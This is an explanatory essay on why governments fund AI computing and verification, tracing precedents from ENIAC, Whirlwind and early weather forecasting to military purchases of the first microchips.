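# What governments fund in AI computing and verification, and why

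## Why governments pay for computing

Governments have paid for computers since the first electronic ones in the 1940s. Today they fund several things that artificial intelligence depends on, including supercomputers for public researchers, chip factories and institutes that test AI models. They have so far spent little on others, such as tools that would let one country check how another uses its AI chips. Explaining the difference requires knowing what the money buys, what form it takes and why officials ask for it.

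### Compute and who owns it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs become useful, and running the model produces answers for users. Both involve repeatedly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor that does many of these calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which chipmakers first designed for drawing images. Google designs its own kind, the TPU. The largest models need many thousands of chips working together, so companies link them in data centers, buildings that supply the chips with electricity, cooling and fast connections. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, counts neighboring buildings as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator and are within about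 10 kilometers of each other.

Private companies own most of this equipment. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's public database, *AI data centers*, lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest site in November 2026. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia had about 7% as much capacity.

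In 1950 the US government spent three times as much on computing research and development as industry did, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support by the National Research Council, which advised the government on science. The government's share fell to about a quarter by the mid-1970s and to 15% in 1979, partly because the government cut back and partly because the industry grew so fast. Those totals consist mostly of product development, and the government still paid for about 40% of computer research alone in the early 1980s. It also remained the main customer for the biggest machines. The National Academies' *The Role of Government in Supercomputing* put federal spending in 2003 at $700 million to $800 million a year, in an American high-end market of about $1 billion.

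AI has since made the largest machines into commercial assets. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the shift to private ownership to the systems' growing economic importance, which attracted private investment. The sums are now far larger than any public computing program. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026) reports that Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That makes about $740 billion, compared with roughly $1 trillion for American defense. At this rate, a government that announces a $1 billion AI supercomputer is matching about twelve hours of the four companies' combined spending. Some of that spending is not on AI equipment (Amazon's figure includes warehouses), and the pace may not last, because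 three of the four spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

Few states can hope to outspend AI companies on computing. Governments can instead buy things the companies have no reason to buy, or try to influence how the companies spend their own money.

### How a state pays, or makes others pay

A research grant pays people to study a question without fixing the answer in advance. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a study of supercomputing policy, recommends grants when the government knows which field it wants to encourage but has little idea what the research will produce. Its example is Mosaic, an early web browser that grew out of a federally supported supercomputer center at the University of Illinois.

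Procurement, by contrast, suits an agency that knows what it needs and can write a specification for it. This works well for desktop computers, where the government is one customer among many. Supercomputers were harder because the government was most of the market, so its choices determined how much competition there was. A single supplier could afford large investments but could also set its price, while splitting purchases among several firms gave each less reason to invest. For fighter aircraft, the Pentagon handles this problem by committing to two or three suppliers over a long period. The council doubted that supercomputer buyers could do the same, because the purchases came from many competing agencies and the technology changed too quickly for long contracts. An agency can also build a machine in its own laboratories, which gives it more control and secrecy but usually costs much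 more.

An advance purchase commitment is between a purchase and a prize. The state promises to buy a product that does not yet exist if somebody makes one to a stated specification. This removes the risk that nobody will buy the product, though the developer still bears the risk of failing to make it. In 2007, several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines suited to poor countries.

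Subsidies and tax credits lower the cost of things firms have their own reasons to do. Tax credits cost little to administer but are hard to target, and critics complain that they pay for research that companies would have done anyway. A government can also take shares in return for its money, as the United States did in 2025 when it converted promised chip grants to Intel into about a tenth of the company. Or it can pay for equipment that many researchers share. According to the National Research Council, federal agencies supplied between 59% and 76% of each year's spending on research equipment in American computer science departments from 1981 to 1995.

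Governments can sometimes make others pay for what they want. AT&T, a government-granted monopoly, financed Bell Laboratories for decades out of telephone rates that regulators approved, and the 1999 study described the research budget as in effect a tax on telephone customers. Current proposals for AI are more modest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest systems. If governments required safety tests, or a tracking feature on every exported chip, companies would likewise bear the cost, and hardly any of it would appear in a public budget. Low public spending on a goal is therefore weak evidence that a government does not care about it.

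### From announcement to payment

Public funding figures differ in how firmly they commit the government to spend. A figure announced by a president or minister is not binding, and it often mixes new money with old or public money with private. In the United States, Congress then has to pass two kinds of law. An authorization sets up a program and limits its spending, and an appropriation provides the money, usually for one year at a time. The agency then picks recipients. For a large industrial award, it may first sign a nonbinding letter of intent that sets out the terms. A final award binds the government, but the government often pays only when the recipient reaches agreed milestones, which may be years later.

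Congress can authorize far more than it appropriates. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, a main funder of academic computer science, for fiscal year 2024. Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion, so the authorized amount was more than 70% higher than the actual funding.

### What there is to verify

Verification means checking a claim about AI without having to trust the party that makes it. It covers three different tasks, which governments treat differently.

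Chip tracking establishes who made a chip, who bought it and which country it is in now. Export controls, the legal limits on which foreign buyers may receive advanced chips, depend on it. Model testing examines what a finished model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help somebody make a pathogen. Checks on use examine what the chips are doing, such as whether a data center is training a new model or only running an existing one, and how much compute the training takes. An agreement between rival states to limit training would need such checks, but most of the methods are still research projects.

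### Four explanations of public spending

The simplest explanation is operational need, meaning that an agency cannot perform a task well enough with what it has. The National Research Council concluded in 1999 that the computing investments of the Defense and Energy departments, NASA and the National Institutes of Health were "ultimately based on agency needs". If this explanation is right, the agency that pays should also use the result. Most of the funding should be procurement, with specifications based on the task, and it should shrink once a commercial product is good enough.

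Agencies' needs should also explain why they refuse to fund some work. When Michael Stonebraker of Berkeley sought support for relational databases, which store information in linked tables, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Office of Naval Research turned him down because the Defense Department was already backing other database work. The National Science Foundation and two other military offices funded him because they saw a fit with their own programs. Needs can also grow as technology improves. The National Research Council observed in its later study that government buyers of supercomputers responded to faster machines by demanding still faster ones. A single mission can therefore sustain funding for decades. In verification, operational need favors checks that some office must carry out this year, such as finding smuggled chips, over policing a limit on training that no treaty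 yet contains.

Rivalry with another country can lead a government to fund computing even where no agency has a defined task for it. In *Technological Change and the International System*, a 2021 political science article, Milner and Solstad model a government under pressure from two groups at home. Established firms reward it for holding back a new technology, while consumers reward it for letting the technology in. The government chooses a level of support, *s*, between 0 and 1. If it then gets into a dispute with another country, a higher *s* improves its chance of prevailing. The competitiveness of the international system, τ, equals the probability of such a dispute divided by a measure of how unequal states' capabilities are. As τ rises, a higher *s* becomes worth more to everyone, including the firms, which would also suffer from a defeat. The firms therefore resist less, and the government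 picks a higher *s*.

Milner and Solstad tested the idea on two centuries of data covering twenty technologies, such as railroads, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries. They found that countries adopted new technologies faster in periods when power was less concentrated in a few states. Because the study measured the adoption of these technologies, it applies to computing budgets only by analogy. It also concerns the whole system of states in a given period and does not try to explain why one country moves faster than another. Mark Zachary Taylor's *The Politics of Innovation* addresses that question more directly. He argues that a country pushes technology hardest when its leaders fear foreign threats more than they fear the people at home who would lose from change, a condition he calls "creative insecurity."

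If rivalry drives government spending on computing, we should expect funding to jump after a foreign advance, and officials to base the amount more on the rival's program than on any task. We should also expect governments to pay extra for domestic supply, and to prefer verification tools that constrain the other side, such as export tracking, over mutual inspections that would open their own data centers to a competitor.

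Economists usually begin their explanation with market failure. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow explained why industry will underinvest in research, and the National Research Council set out the theory at length in 1999. Any number of people can use an idea without using it up, and its discoverer finds it costly to stop them. A firm that pays for research thus collects only part of the benefit, so firms will do some basic research, but less than society would want. Technical standards have a similar problem, because a standard becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, but it may not be worthwhile for any single firm to design one and give it away. The council named public standards institutes as one remedy.

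A government that followed this reasoning would fund basic research, standards and methods of measurement, but not what companies already build. It would have good reason to fund verification, because a dependable way to check how chips are used would benefit many companies and governments but might earn its inventor little. It would have little reason to fund the largest AI data centers. The council noted that under some conditions firms even spend too much, because arriving six months before a competitor can be worth far more to a company than to the public.

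But market failure is a theory of what governments ought to fund, and governments do not always follow it. In *Getting Up to Speed*, the council considered whether the federal government should support supercomputing to make American products more competitive, and dismissed the idea in a footnote as one that most economists reject. Yet the council's 1999 study had recorded that the federal government gave $100 million a year to SEMATECH, a consortium of chipmakers, after American firms lost market share.

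The remaining explanation is pressure from industries and regions that stand to receive the money. If it is right, contracts should be spread across many electoral districts, domestic suppliers should be protected, and programs should outlive their purpose. In *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology* (1983), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll argued that technology projects are at first a rather unattractive way to hand out local benefits. Once a project is under way, however, politicians have reasons to rush the research to reach a demonstration, to continue after the expected payoff has fallen below the cost, and to redefine the goals so that commercial failure matters less. Cohen and Noll compared these predictions with the Clinch River Breeder Reactor and the space shuttle, and both appeared to fit, though two projects are too few for a strong test.

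In one supercomputer dispute, pressure from a supplier outweighed an agency's need. In 1996 the organization that runs the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a federally funded laboratory, decided to lease machines from NEC of Japan for weather and climate modeling. Cray Research, a losing bidder, filed a complaint that the price was unfairly low. The center replied that Cray's hardware did not meet its minimum specifications. But by late 1997 the government had imposed duties of 173% to 454% on Japanese supercomputers, which kept them out of the American market. The center went almost two years without an upgrade, according to the National Research Council.

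Most programs can plausibly be justified by more than one of these motives, and their sponsors usually cite more than one. The motives lead to different decisions about who writes the specification, whether a better foreign machine would be acceptable, and what happens to the budget after the original need has gone.

### Famous successes as evidence

Histories of publicly funded computing rely heavily on a few successes. *Funding the future*, Haddad's September 2026 retrospective for the news site Nextgov, covers the US Army's ENIAC computer, the internet and GPS, and quotes the historian Matthew Hersch's view that the digital electronic computer would not exist without American government support. That may be true, but it can't be tested, and Haddad's account also includes the electronic code-breaking computers that Britain built in secret during the Second World War. The National Research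 Council conceded in 1999 that history cannot show what directions computing might have taken without federal money, and its study credits the personal computer mostly to industry.

The larger problem is that failed projects are missing from the evidence. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen and Noll examined six federal technology projects. Only one, NASA's communications satellite, proved worth its cost, according to Michaud's summary in a newspaper interview, *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*. None of the six was a computer, so the ratio does not apply directly to computing, but it is much lower than ENIAC and the internet would suggest. Unplanned benefits do not settle the matter either, because, as the National Research Council pointed out, they are free only if the program was worth undertaking for its own sake. And a list of needs that attracted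 public money, however long, does not show how many equally pressing needs attracted none.

The reasons agencies give for funding computing require the same suspicion. DARPA built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, so that researchers could make fuller use of computers at distant sites. Few people foresaw how popular email would become, and fewer still foresaw the World Wide Web, but it is easy now to describe the program as a bet on both. This is partly forgetfulness, but it owes more to the incentive that Cohen and Noll identified. Officials with a struggling program gain by finding it a new purpose, and they can cite national security or a foreign rival to justify almost any computer. An agency's original funding request is therefore better evidence of its motive than what it said after the machine became famous.

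## Firing tables, air defense and weather forecasts

The US Army's first contract for ENIAC, on June 5, 1943, required only six months of "research and development of an electronic numerical integrator and computer" and a report, for which the Army agreed to pay the University of Pennsylvania $61,700. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) traces the request mainly to the Army's need to calculate firing tables, which artillery crews used to aim their guns.

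### The firing-table backlog

A firing table lists the angle at which a crew should set a particular gun to reach each distance with a particular shell and propelling charge. It also gives corrections for wind, air temperature, air density, shell weight and sometimes the earth's rotation. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories in Aberdeen, Maryland, made the tables. The laboratory's official history, *Ballisticians in War and Peace*, describes artillery without them as "relatively useless" in wartime. Every combination of weapon and ammunition needed its own table, and the war produced many new weapons.

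Air resistance made trajectories hard to calculate. Gravity accelerates a shell downward at a constant rate, but air resistance depends on the shell's speed and the density of the air, which both change throughout the flight. No formula gives the landing point directly, so the laboratory's staff worked in small steps. In the simplest version, a shell has horizontal speed *u* and vertical speed *w*. Over a short time Δ*t*, *u* changes by −*Eu*Δ*t* and *w* by −(*g* + *Ew*)Δ*t*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *E* is a drag factor that the person calculating has to look up again for the current speed and height. The new speeds give the shell's new position, from which the next step begins. Repeating these steps until the shell hits the ground gives the trajectory for a single firing angle.

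A skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate the trajectory of a shell that flew for 60 seconds. The laboratory's differential analyzer, a large mechanical device that represented changing quantities by the rotation of disks, took 15 minutes. ENIAC eventually took 30 seconds, according to Weik's figures.

How much work was a whole table? Between February and June 1945, according to the laboratory's history, the analyzer at Aberdeen computed 1,560 trajectories for ten tables, or 156 per table on average. Multiplying gives:

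| Method | One trajectory | A firing table of 156 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Desk calculator | 20 hours | 3,120 hours |
| Differential analyzer | 15 minutes | 39 hours |
| ENIAC | 30 seconds | 78 minutes |

One person working 40 hours a week would thus have needed a year and a half to produce a table by hand. But the work could have taken anywhere from about 1,900 to 40,000 hours, since the University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours per trajectory and some accounts give 2,000 or more trajectories per table.

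The analyzer also produced much less than its speed suggests. At 15 minutes each, 1,560 trajectories take 390 hours, about a ninth of the five months. Some of the remaining time went to test runs and theoretical work. *Faster, Faster*, a historical account of ENIAC, points out that setting up the machine for a new problem also took time. Faster calculation alone would not have removed these delays, and ENIAC had long setup delays of its own. Its operators programmed it by setting switches and plugging in cables, and before the laboratory modified it in 1948, preparing it for a new problem could take weeks.

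Before turning to an electronic machine, the laboratory added staff and equipment. It hired more people early in 1942, but work still piled up. That June the Army contracted for exclusive use of a larger analyzer at the university's Moore School of Electrical Engineering, and both analyzers then ran day and night, according to the U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961). Polachek (1997) recalls in *Before the ENIAC* that at one point more than 100 female students were doing the calculations and the backlog was still growing. John Mauchly, an instructor at the school, had proposed an electronic machine in 1942, and the Army took up the idea in the spring of 1943.

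ENIAC was a risky purchase. In a talk reprinted in *50 Years of Army Computing From ENIAC to MSRC* (Bergin, 2000), Herman Goldstine, the mathematician and officer who supervised the project, calculated that the machine had 1.7 billion opportunities for failure every second. It had more than 17,000 vacuum tubes and a clock that ticked 100,000 times a second, and any tube could cause an error at any tick. Some electronics experts doubted that it would work. Colonel Paul Gillon, who was responsible for the Army's ballistic research, expected strong opposition but backed the project anyway.

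Nine supplements raised the price to $486,804.22, almost eight times the original amount. At least part of the increase paid for added work, because the first contract covered six months of research and a report, and the supplements added a working machine. When the engineers considered a new kind of memory, Gillon insisted on proven circuits that could hold only twenty numbers, because the Army needed a machine it could use soon. He arranged a separate contract for a second computer, EDVAC, to use the new memory.

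Engineers finished assembling ENIAC in the fall of 1945, too late for the war, and the Army accepted it in July 1946. Its first problem was a hydrogen bomb calculation for the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. ENIAC later computed ballistic tables for the Army and Air Force, although its intended users were slow to trust it. Harry Reed, who programmed it in the 1950s, recalled in his talk in Bergin's volume that the table makers insisted on smoothing its results by hand. They stopped when the Army acquired an atomic cannon. Its shells had to burst in the air, so each table had to cover many heights as well as many distances, which was too much to smooth by hand.

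The Army signed the ENIAC contract in 1943 because it needed firing tables. By 1946 the wartime emergency had passed, and the machine was valuable because it could also handle other agencies' problems.

### Whirlwind gets a second sponsor

The Whirlwind computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came much closer to cancellation. It began in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator. The Navy used simulators to train pilots and test designs, but each new aircraft needed its own specially built computer, so the Navy wanted one simulator that could imitate any aircraft. Jay Forrester, who led the computer work, found that the usual analog machines, which represent numbers as physical quantities such as voltages, would be too slow. In early 1946 he decided to build a digital computer, and he widened the goal from a simulator to a general-purpose machine.

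Whirlwind's cost rose as the project became more ambitious. Forrester had planned to spend $875,000 over two years. According to the National Research Council's 1999 history, his estimate reached $1.9 million in March 1946 and almost $3 million in 1947. By 1949 Whirlwind took up nearly 65% of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics research budget and almost a tenth of its spending on contract research. The office planned to cut the project's funding from $1.15 million a year to $250,000 in 1951, as part of a Defense Department effort to centralize computer research.

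The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and its bombers could reach American cities. George Valley, an MIT physicist, began pressing the Air Force that year to improve air defense and became chairman of its air defense committee. He saw that Whirlwind might do a job no other machine could, and persuaded the Air Force to pay for it.

An air defense system had to combine reports from many radars into aircraft tracks and show them to operators in time to direct interceptors. A firing table is still useful if it arrives a day late, but a bomber flying at 400 miles an hour covers nearly seven miles in a minute, so its reported position is soon out of date. Computing that keeps pace with outside events is called real-time computing. Forrester's machine could be used for air defense because it had been designed for the simulator, which also needed real-time computing to respond when the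 pilot moved the controls.

Whirlwind still lacked a good enough memory. Several other research groups stored data as pulses of sound in tubes of mercury, but a computer had to wait for the right pulse to come around. Forrester tried electrostatic tubes, which stored data as spots of charge, but found them expensive, unreliable and small in capacity. He then developed magnetic-core memory. Each core was a small ring of magnetic material that held one binary digit, a 0 or a 1, depending on the direction in which it was magnetized. Wires through the rings let the computer go straight to any item, and the rings kept their contents without constant refreshing. Forrester's group demonstrated a prototype in late 1951 and had replaced Whirlwind's whole memory with cores by 1953. The core memory could retrieve an item in nine millionths of a second.

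By the end, the Navy had spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind and the Air Force $13.8 million. The Air Force then bought production versions, which MIT and IBM designed together, for an air-defense network called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). Each of its 23 direction centers had two computers, one running and one on standby, and received data from more than 100 sources. The first center opened in 1958 and the last in 1963. The National Research Council puts SAGE's total cost at $8 billion to $12 billion.

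IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned over $500 million, at most about 6% of the system's cost. This revenue helped IBM become the world's largest computer maker. At the project's peak, 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees worked on it. MIT licensed core memory widely and earned $25 million in royalties from nongovernment sales. The RAND Corporation, an Air Force research contractor, set up an organization to write SAGE's software. By 1963, that organization had trained more than 10,000 people, and 6,000 of them had moved to other employers.

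SAGE was less successful as a defense. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 shifted American fears from bombers to missiles, which SAGE was not designed to stop, and the system was out of date by the time the Air Force completed it. The centers operated into the mid-1980s but never faced a real attack, so nobody knows how well they would have coped with one.

Forrester broadened Whirlwind's goal in 1946, but this only made the Navy's problem worse. A different agency rescued the project because it had an urgent task of its own and was willing to pay for the machine out of its own budget. Whirlwind therefore differed from the struggling projects that Cohen and Noll warned about, whose backers find a new goal when the old one fails. An official who wants to know whether a program's new purpose is genuine could reasonably ask whether the people with that purpose are offering money.

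### Five weather services

Weather forecasting depends on the same kind of step-by-step calculation as a shell's trajectory. A forecaster starts with measurements of the atmosphere, uses physical equations to work out how it will change over a short period, and repeats. Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed the idea in 1904. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson described how to do it and tried the calculation by hand, with poor results. In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, working with the mathematician John von Neumann, published the first successful computer forecasts, which had taken 33 days and nights of running ENIAC. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute.

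Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, compares how five countries turned this experiment into a routine service:

| Country | Weather service's first computer | First operational computer forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 (BESK) | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 (IBM 701) | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 (IBM 704) | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 (Bendix G-20) | 1963 |
| United Kingdom | 1959 (Ferranti Meteor) | 1965 |

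The dates match in every country except the United Kingdom, and Yang concludes that weather agencies needed large computers of their own. Before the British and Canadian agencies had them, they bought or borrowed time on other people's machines. The British Meteorological Office used one owned by the catering company Lyons, and later worked at weekends on Manchester University's. But five countries is a small sample, and the cause could run the other way, because a service that has decided to issue computer forecasts will naturally buy a computer. Sweden also doesn't fit the conclusion well, because BESK was a national machine with expensive time, and the forecasters still had to find somebody to pay for it.

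Britain had a computer for six years before it issued routine forecasts, partly because the machine was weak. By Yang's figures, the IBM that Japan bought in the same year was forty times as fast. Yang suspects that the British government's wish to support domestic manufacturers held the forecasters back. The head of the British research program also preferred a more realistic model of the atmosphere, in which air density depended on temperature as well as pressure. This model needed more computing than the simpler American one, and the British had less computing available. In 1965 the office got a better computer and a new director, John Mason, who announced that operational forecasts would start within a month of his arrival. His staff had asked for another six to twelve months, but they met the deadline. Because the computer and the director changed in the same year, it is hard to say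 which mattered more.

Institutions made a clearer difference in Sweden. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a leading meteorologist who had returned from the United States, first took his proposal to the civilian weather institute, whose leaders thought anything so experimental belonged in a university. He then went to the Air Force's weather service. Its head believed conventional forecasting had stopped improving, and he could easily find the money in a military budget. In September 1954, 45,000 troops held an exercise that included protection against nuclear weapons. High-altitude winds would determine where the simulated fallout went, and the computer predicted them much better than human forecasters did. The civilian institute began its own operational forecasts only in 1961. As with Whirlwind, a military user with a specific task provided the money when a more obvious sponsor would not. Whirlwind's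 earlier sponsor had lost interest, while the Swedish institute had never been interested.

The American weather services were more patient. In 1953 the civilian Weather Bureau and the weather services of the Air Force and Navy set up a joint unit, which chose to produce forecasts every day instead of continuing research until the methods were ready. The early results were disappointing, but accuracy began to improve in 1958, and the computer forecasts started to outperform human ones in about 1960. For roughly five years the government paid for a service no better than the one it already had. However, the unit learned from daily use what to fix, such as the slow handling of incoming data.

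Yang's third factor is talent. Rossby brought foreign colleagues to Stockholm, while Japan lost researchers. The Tokyo group published original work within months of Charney's paper despite having little money and only a slow electromechanical computer. Its largest sponsor was a newspaper, and its graduate students tutored to get by. Nearly a dozen of them later emigrated to American universities. Japan began operational forecasts in 1959, the same year it got a proper computer, so the departures do not seem to have delayed that step, though they may have affected later research.

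Researchers in different countries shared some of this work, and "arms race" is a misleading name for most of it. Charney's institute hosted a Japanese researcher for two years, and Rossby's Swedish journal published the ENIAC forecasts. Yang reports few government decisions made because another country was ahead. But in 1948, when the State Department indicated that it would tightly control computer exports, Sweden gave up trying to buy American machines and built its own. One of them, BESK, was briefly the fastest computer in the world in 1953. After Washington relaxed the controls in the 1960s, competition from IBM helped destroy Sweden's computer industry.

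### Business demand

Someone would almost certainly have built computers without these agencies. By 1943, engineers at IBM and RCA had designed electronic calculating circuits, and National Cash Register was looking into vacuum tubes for its machines. *Faster, Faster* accepts that somebody would eventually have built an electronic computer even without the Army's need for firing tables. In Iowa, the physicist John Atanasoff had nearly completed an electronic machine for solving equations before the Army signed its contract, although it never did useful work. Lyons built its computer for its own business. AT&T developed digital technology mostly for civilian purposes, which suggests that a company with a large enough need and a secure income could develop such technology without a military sponsor.

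The case for public money is stronger on timing. Kempf (1961), who wrote the Ordnance Corps history, argues that national defense could not wait for commercial demand to produce computers. As an Army historian he had reason to favor that view, but the dates support him. According to Weik, nobody applied electronic computers to commercial problems until about 1951. By Kempf's figures, annual American investment in computing equipment was $10 million in 1953, $100 million in 1956 and more than $1 billion in 1961. Before 1960 the government supplied about three-quarters of the money in the field, and federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development. IBM built its 701 partly because the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had each promised to buy at least one.

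Without these customers, companies would probably have built computers later and started with accounting machines. They had much less reason to build anything like Whirlwind. Payroll didn't need immediate results, and no firm in 1950 was likely to pay millions of dollars for a computer that could respond within moments to a hundred sources of data. Businesses did eventually want real-time computing. IBM's SABRE airline reservation system, which drew partly on SAGE, reached the market in 1964, more than a decade after the Air Force had started paying for real-time computing.

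## Missiles and spacecraft as early buyers of microchips

In 1962 American companies sold about $4 million worth of microchips, and the federal government bought essentially all of them. A microchip, or integrated circuit, is a single piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that contains several transistors and other electronic parts and the connections between them. In earlier equipment, workers had to solder these parts together. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the industry, credits two decisions with moving chips into large-scale production. NASA announced in 1962 that it would use them in the guidance computer of the Apollo spacecraft, and shortly afterward the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of a new missile, Minuteman II.

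### The cost of failure and weight

The Air Force became interested in chips because its electronics kept breaking down. According to Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a history from about 1965, the B-58 bomber had twelve times as many active electronic components (those that switch or amplify signals) as the B-17 of the Second World War. After the war, some complex airborne equipment ran for only minutes between failures. Transistors were more reliable than vacuum tubes, but the number of parts grew fast enough to offset the improvement.

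If a machine needs all *n* of its parts to work, and each part survives a mission with probability *p*, independently of the others, the machine survives with probability *p*ⁿ. A machine with 10,000 parts, each 99.99% reliable, would survive only 37% of its missions. In 1958 the Air Force asked for devices at least ten times as reliable as existing components. If each part failed a tenth as often, the same machine would survive 90% of its missions. Chips also helped because many failures happened at the connections between parts, and a chip has most of its connections inside it.

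Weight was the other problem. In 1962 the Air Force wanted Minuteman to fly farther without carrying a smaller payload or becoming less reliable. It could develop a better propulsion system, which would be expensive, or shrink the guidance electronics, which the rocket had to accelerate along with the warhead. Autonetics, the North American Aviation division working on the guidance system, compared chips with two rival ways of miniaturizing circuits and recommended chips. The Air Force could therefore justify paying much more for chips than for ordinary transistors, as long as the chips cost less than new rocket motors.

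NASA had similar reasons for buying microchips. Every extra pound on a trip to the moon required more fuel, and no technician could reach a crew in space to repair a computer. The finished Apollo computer weighed about 70 pounds and used 55 watts, less power than many light bulbs.

Size and reliability mattered less to most commercial buyers, because an office computer stands on a floor and a technician can replace a faulty circuit board. IBM, which in 1960 was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against integrated circuits for its System/360 computers. The first commercial product to contain a chip was a Zenith hearing aid, which, like the computer in a missile or spacecraft, had to be small.

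The military was used to paying more than private customers for semiconductors. In the second half of the 1950s it paid roughly twice as much per device, according to Slomovic, while *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) puts the difference for transistors at four times. High chip prices mattered less in very expensive equipment. The guidance system of the later Minuteman III cost $510,000 in 1970, according to *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (Shirriff, 2024), so a thousand chips at $20 each would have made up only about 4% of its cost.

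### Sales, shares and prices

Slomovic gives the government's purchases for each year from 1962 to 1968. Air Force Systems Command counted about 2 million chips shipped in 1964 and forecast 8 million for 1965 and 27 million for 1966. Dividing annual sales by these numbers gives rough average prices:

| Year | Total chip sales | Government purchases | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
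| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | – |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | – |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | about $20 |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | about $10 |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | about $5.50 |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | – |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | – |

The government shares before 1965 are estimates, and the prices for 1965 and 1966 depend on forecasts of how many chips companies would ship. A November 1965 article in *Electronics World*, reproduced on the website RF Cafe, gives an average price of about $20 for 1963 and projects $1 for 1970. The 1963 figure looks low compared with the 1964 estimate, because Air Force Systems Command described prices falling sharply between the two years.

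A few programs accounted for much of the demand. Texas Instruments won a contract in the fall of 1962 to develop and produce 13 custom circuits for Minuteman II, and by 1965 the missile had passed Apollo as the largest single user of chips, according to the Computer History Museum. BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* (1965) reported that a division of North American Aviation had ordered $16 million worth of chips, probably for Minuteman. The order equaled a fifth of all American chip sales that year.

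Government purchases of chips grew every year, even as the government's share of sales fell. From 1962 through 1965, the government paid $111 million of the $140 million that chipmakers earned from chips, or 79%. Commercial customers bought most of their chips later, when prices were much lower.

### The learning curve

Part of the fall in price came from experience. The cost of making one unit of a product often falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The unit cost is then *c*(*Q*) = *c*₁*Q*⁻ᵇ, where *Q* is the total number made, *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit, and *b* measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. For chips, the main source of improvement was yield, the fraction of finished chips that work. A factory that learns to raise its yield from 20 good chips per batch of 100 to 40 halves its cost per good chip, as long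 as the batch costs the same.

The records for silicon transistors are more complete than those for early chips, and Fairchild's process for making the transistors also became the basis for making chips. Adding up the annual sales that Langlois and Steinmueller report from 1957 onward gives:

| Year | Cumulative sales since 1957 | Average price | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 56 million | $4.39 | |
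| 1963 | 107 million | $2.65 | −40% |
| 1964 | 225 million | $1.46 | −45% |
| 1965 | 500 million | $0.86 | −41% |

Cumulative sales grew almost ninefold over the three years, which is 3.15 doublings. If each doubling cut the price by 40%, the 1965 price would be $4.39 × 0.6^3.15, or about $0.88, close to the actual price of $0.86. A 40% cut per doubling corresponds to a *b* of about 0.74.

The fit is much worse in earlier years. From 1957 to 1959 cumulative sales nearly doubled three times, but the price fell by only 18% in total. Langlois and Steinmueller attribute the steep fall that followed to Fairchild's new process, so the curve reflects an invention as well as practice. The curve also tracks prices, not costs, and the average price would have fallen anyway as cheaper commercial parts made up more of the sales. For the memory chips of the 1970s, Slomovic reports a drop of 32% per doubling.

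Early purchases can matter more than their size suggests, partly because of the learning curve, in which production costs fall as manufacturers gain practice. A commercial customer who would buy a chip at $5 has no reason to pay $20 so that others can buy it for $5 later. The Air Force and NASA had missions that made the chip worth buying at the higher price, and their orders gave manufacturers that practice.

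### Who paid for the inventions

The armed services tried to develop smaller electronics and mostly backed the wrong methods. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963, mainly at RCA, on stackable modules of separate parts. The Navy funded circuits made from thin films. The Air Force began a program called molecular electronics in 1959, with a $2 million contract for Westinghouse to make blocks of material that would perform whole functions without having a counterpart for each part of an ordinary circuit. According to Slomovic, the chip as it later developed did not fit any of these programs.

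Jack Kilby demonstrated the first working circuit made entirely of semiconductor parts at Texas Instruments in 1958. He had no government funding, though the company knew the military was interested. At Fairchild, Jean Hoerni developed the planar process, which makes many transistors at once on a flat piece of silicon, and Robert Noyce saw how to use it to make complete circuits. Fairchild also developed its first commercial chips without government support. Even Air Force Systems Command acknowledges this, although its commander's foreword credits the birth of the chip to Defense Department policy, Air Force management and industry's response.

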